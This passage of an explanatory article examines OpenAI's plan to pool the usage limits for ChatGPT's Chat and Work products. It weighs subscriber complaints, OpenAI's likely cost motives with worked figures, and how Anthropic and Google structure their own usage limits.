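The first objections came within days of the announcement. TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'*, an opinion piece by Eric Hal Schwartz, appeared on 3 November. Schwartz wrote that users could more conveniently start complicated projects from an ordinary conversation, but he suspected that plenty of paying customers would dislike having one allowance for both products in return. The subheading warns that the change could make ChatGPT less appealing to "everyday subscribers". In the example above, these subscribers would lose the least, unless Chat gets a five-hour limit.

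According to the TechCrunch article, subscribers on social media and OpenAI's community forum feared they would get less access to advanced reasoning models for the same price. *ChatGPT users may hit limits sooner as OpenAI merges Chat and Work* (Sunil, 2026) reported that one X user accused OpenAI of "killing" the only feature that made the subscription worth having. According to AiSeek, others expected the combined interface to be more crowded and harder to navigate.

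Almost all of these objections are predictions. On 3 November no subscriber was known to have the shared allowance, and three weeks later only a small group of Pro users had the merged version. The objections show that some people value a separate allowance for reasoning in Chat, but they are not evidence of how large the new allowance is.

In an older forum post about the separate limits, *Paying for ChatGPT Plus Just to Be Locked Out*, a subscriber complained about reaching the weekly limit and having to wait four days. They said they could accept limits and even higher prices, but wanted something to fall back on, such as slower responses or a weaker model. After the merger, subscribers will still be able to fall back on Instant for conversation, but no longer on the reasoning models in Chat.

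In *Codex allowance for ChatGPT Business seats feels much less durable than Plus*, a Business user reported reaching the Codex limit much faster after a reset. Their allowance may well have run out faster, but that doesn't show that OpenAI had reduced it. A harder task, a larger model or a metering fault could have had the same effect. OpenAI's current message estimates for Plus and Business Standard are nearly identical, so they wouldn't explain a large difference between the two plans.

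Complaints are also a poor guide to how many people are affected, because subscribers who notice no change have little reason to post. Those from late November are especially hard to interpret because OpenAI corrected its counting of GPT-6.2 usage that week. *ChatGPT und Codex teilen sich bald ein Limit* (Cornelißen, 2026) rightly treats that correction as independent of the merger. A report that someone's allowance now runs out faster could stem from the correction, the merger or neither.

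Complaints can still influence OpenAI. In October it cancelled its plan to halve the Pro 200 allowance, and McNeal attributes the cancellation to subscriber backlash.

### Why OpenAI is pooling the limits

OpenAI's main reason for pooling the limits is the interface. According to AiSeek, the company considered the division between Chat and Work awkward. If the merged version kept separate limits, discussing an idea would count against one allowance and working on it against another, so a user could run out of one halfway through. A single allowance avoids this. That is a good reason to pool the limits, but not to make the total smaller than the sum of the separate limits.

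Banasiak doubts that simplicity is the real motive and thinks OpenAI is far more likely to be cutting costs. The TechCrunch article also mentions rising infrastructure costs and pressure on computing resources, but as background on the whole industry, not as OpenAI's explanation. Neither article has evidence that the merger will save OpenAI money.

A shared allowance might not reduce total use. In the example with 1,000 subscribers, total use under separate limits is 33,250 units a week. If OpenAI set the shared allowance to the full sum of the separate ones, programmers and writers could use the portion that separate limits had kept them from using, and total use could rise by up to 3,750 units, or 11%. With a shared total of 80, the ten heavy users would use 200 fewer units, but programmers and writers could use 1,950 more.

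If everyone who used to reach a limit now uses the whole shared allowance, OpenAI breaks even at a total of 62.5 units, 37.5% below the previous maximum of 100. If people don't use the extra flexibility, any total below 100 saves a little, but even at 60 units the saving is only about 2%, because so few people use that much. OpenAI could therefore have a reason to set the total below the previous maximum even if it only wanted to keep its costs the same.

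The spokesperson also told TechCrunch that OpenAI would keep improving efficiency so that subscribers get more from their plans. In July an OpenAI executive said that optimisations to GPT-5.6 gave ChatGPT users 10% more usage, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is learning from Gemini's trouble with usage limits* (2026). In the example, a 10% gain would make a shared total of 60 equivalent to 66, which is enough for the programmer but leaves the heavy user of both 34 units short. A total of 80 would become equivalent to 88, and would need a 25% gain to reach the full 100.

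OpenAI has not promised a particular gain or a date for one. It can also use efficiency to justify cutting allowances, as it did in September when it planned to halve Pro 200's.

### How Anthropic and Google limit usage

Anthropic had already made chat and coding count towards the same limits in 2025, when it added its coding agent, Claude Code, to the Pro and Max subscriptions for its AI assistant, Claude. In September 2026, it also brought Claude's chat and Cowork, its counterpart to Work, into one interface, according to the TechCrunch article.

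Anthropic took the opposite approach with agents made by other companies. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic again let subscribers use tools such as OpenClaw with their plans, but with a separate monthly credit. A person might send dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while an agent can make thousands of requests. The separate credit keeps an outside agent from using up the allowance the subscriber needs for conversation, but the subscriber can't move unused credit to conversation. Many subscribers disliked this arrangement too, and some said they were switching to Codex.

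On 20 May 2026, Google began basing limits in its Gemini app on the complexity of the prompt, the features used and the length of the chat, according to a notice that a subscriber quoted in the forum thread *Usage limits in gemini ai pro*. The allowance renews every five hours until the subscriber reaches a weekly limit. ChatGPT Plus users would get the same arrangement if OpenAI's five-hour limit covered Chat.

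Google described the new limits as "product-based" and planned to extend them to other products, starting with its video tool Flow and its coding tool Antigravity. This suggests that each product has its own limit, so coding in Antigravity would not use up the allowance for conversation in Gemini. Google told AI Pro subscribers that their limit was four times that of people without a subscription, but gave no absolute amount in the notice. Google also said that the new system "should allow you to maintain the same experience", while removing the 1,000 monthly AI credits from the plan.
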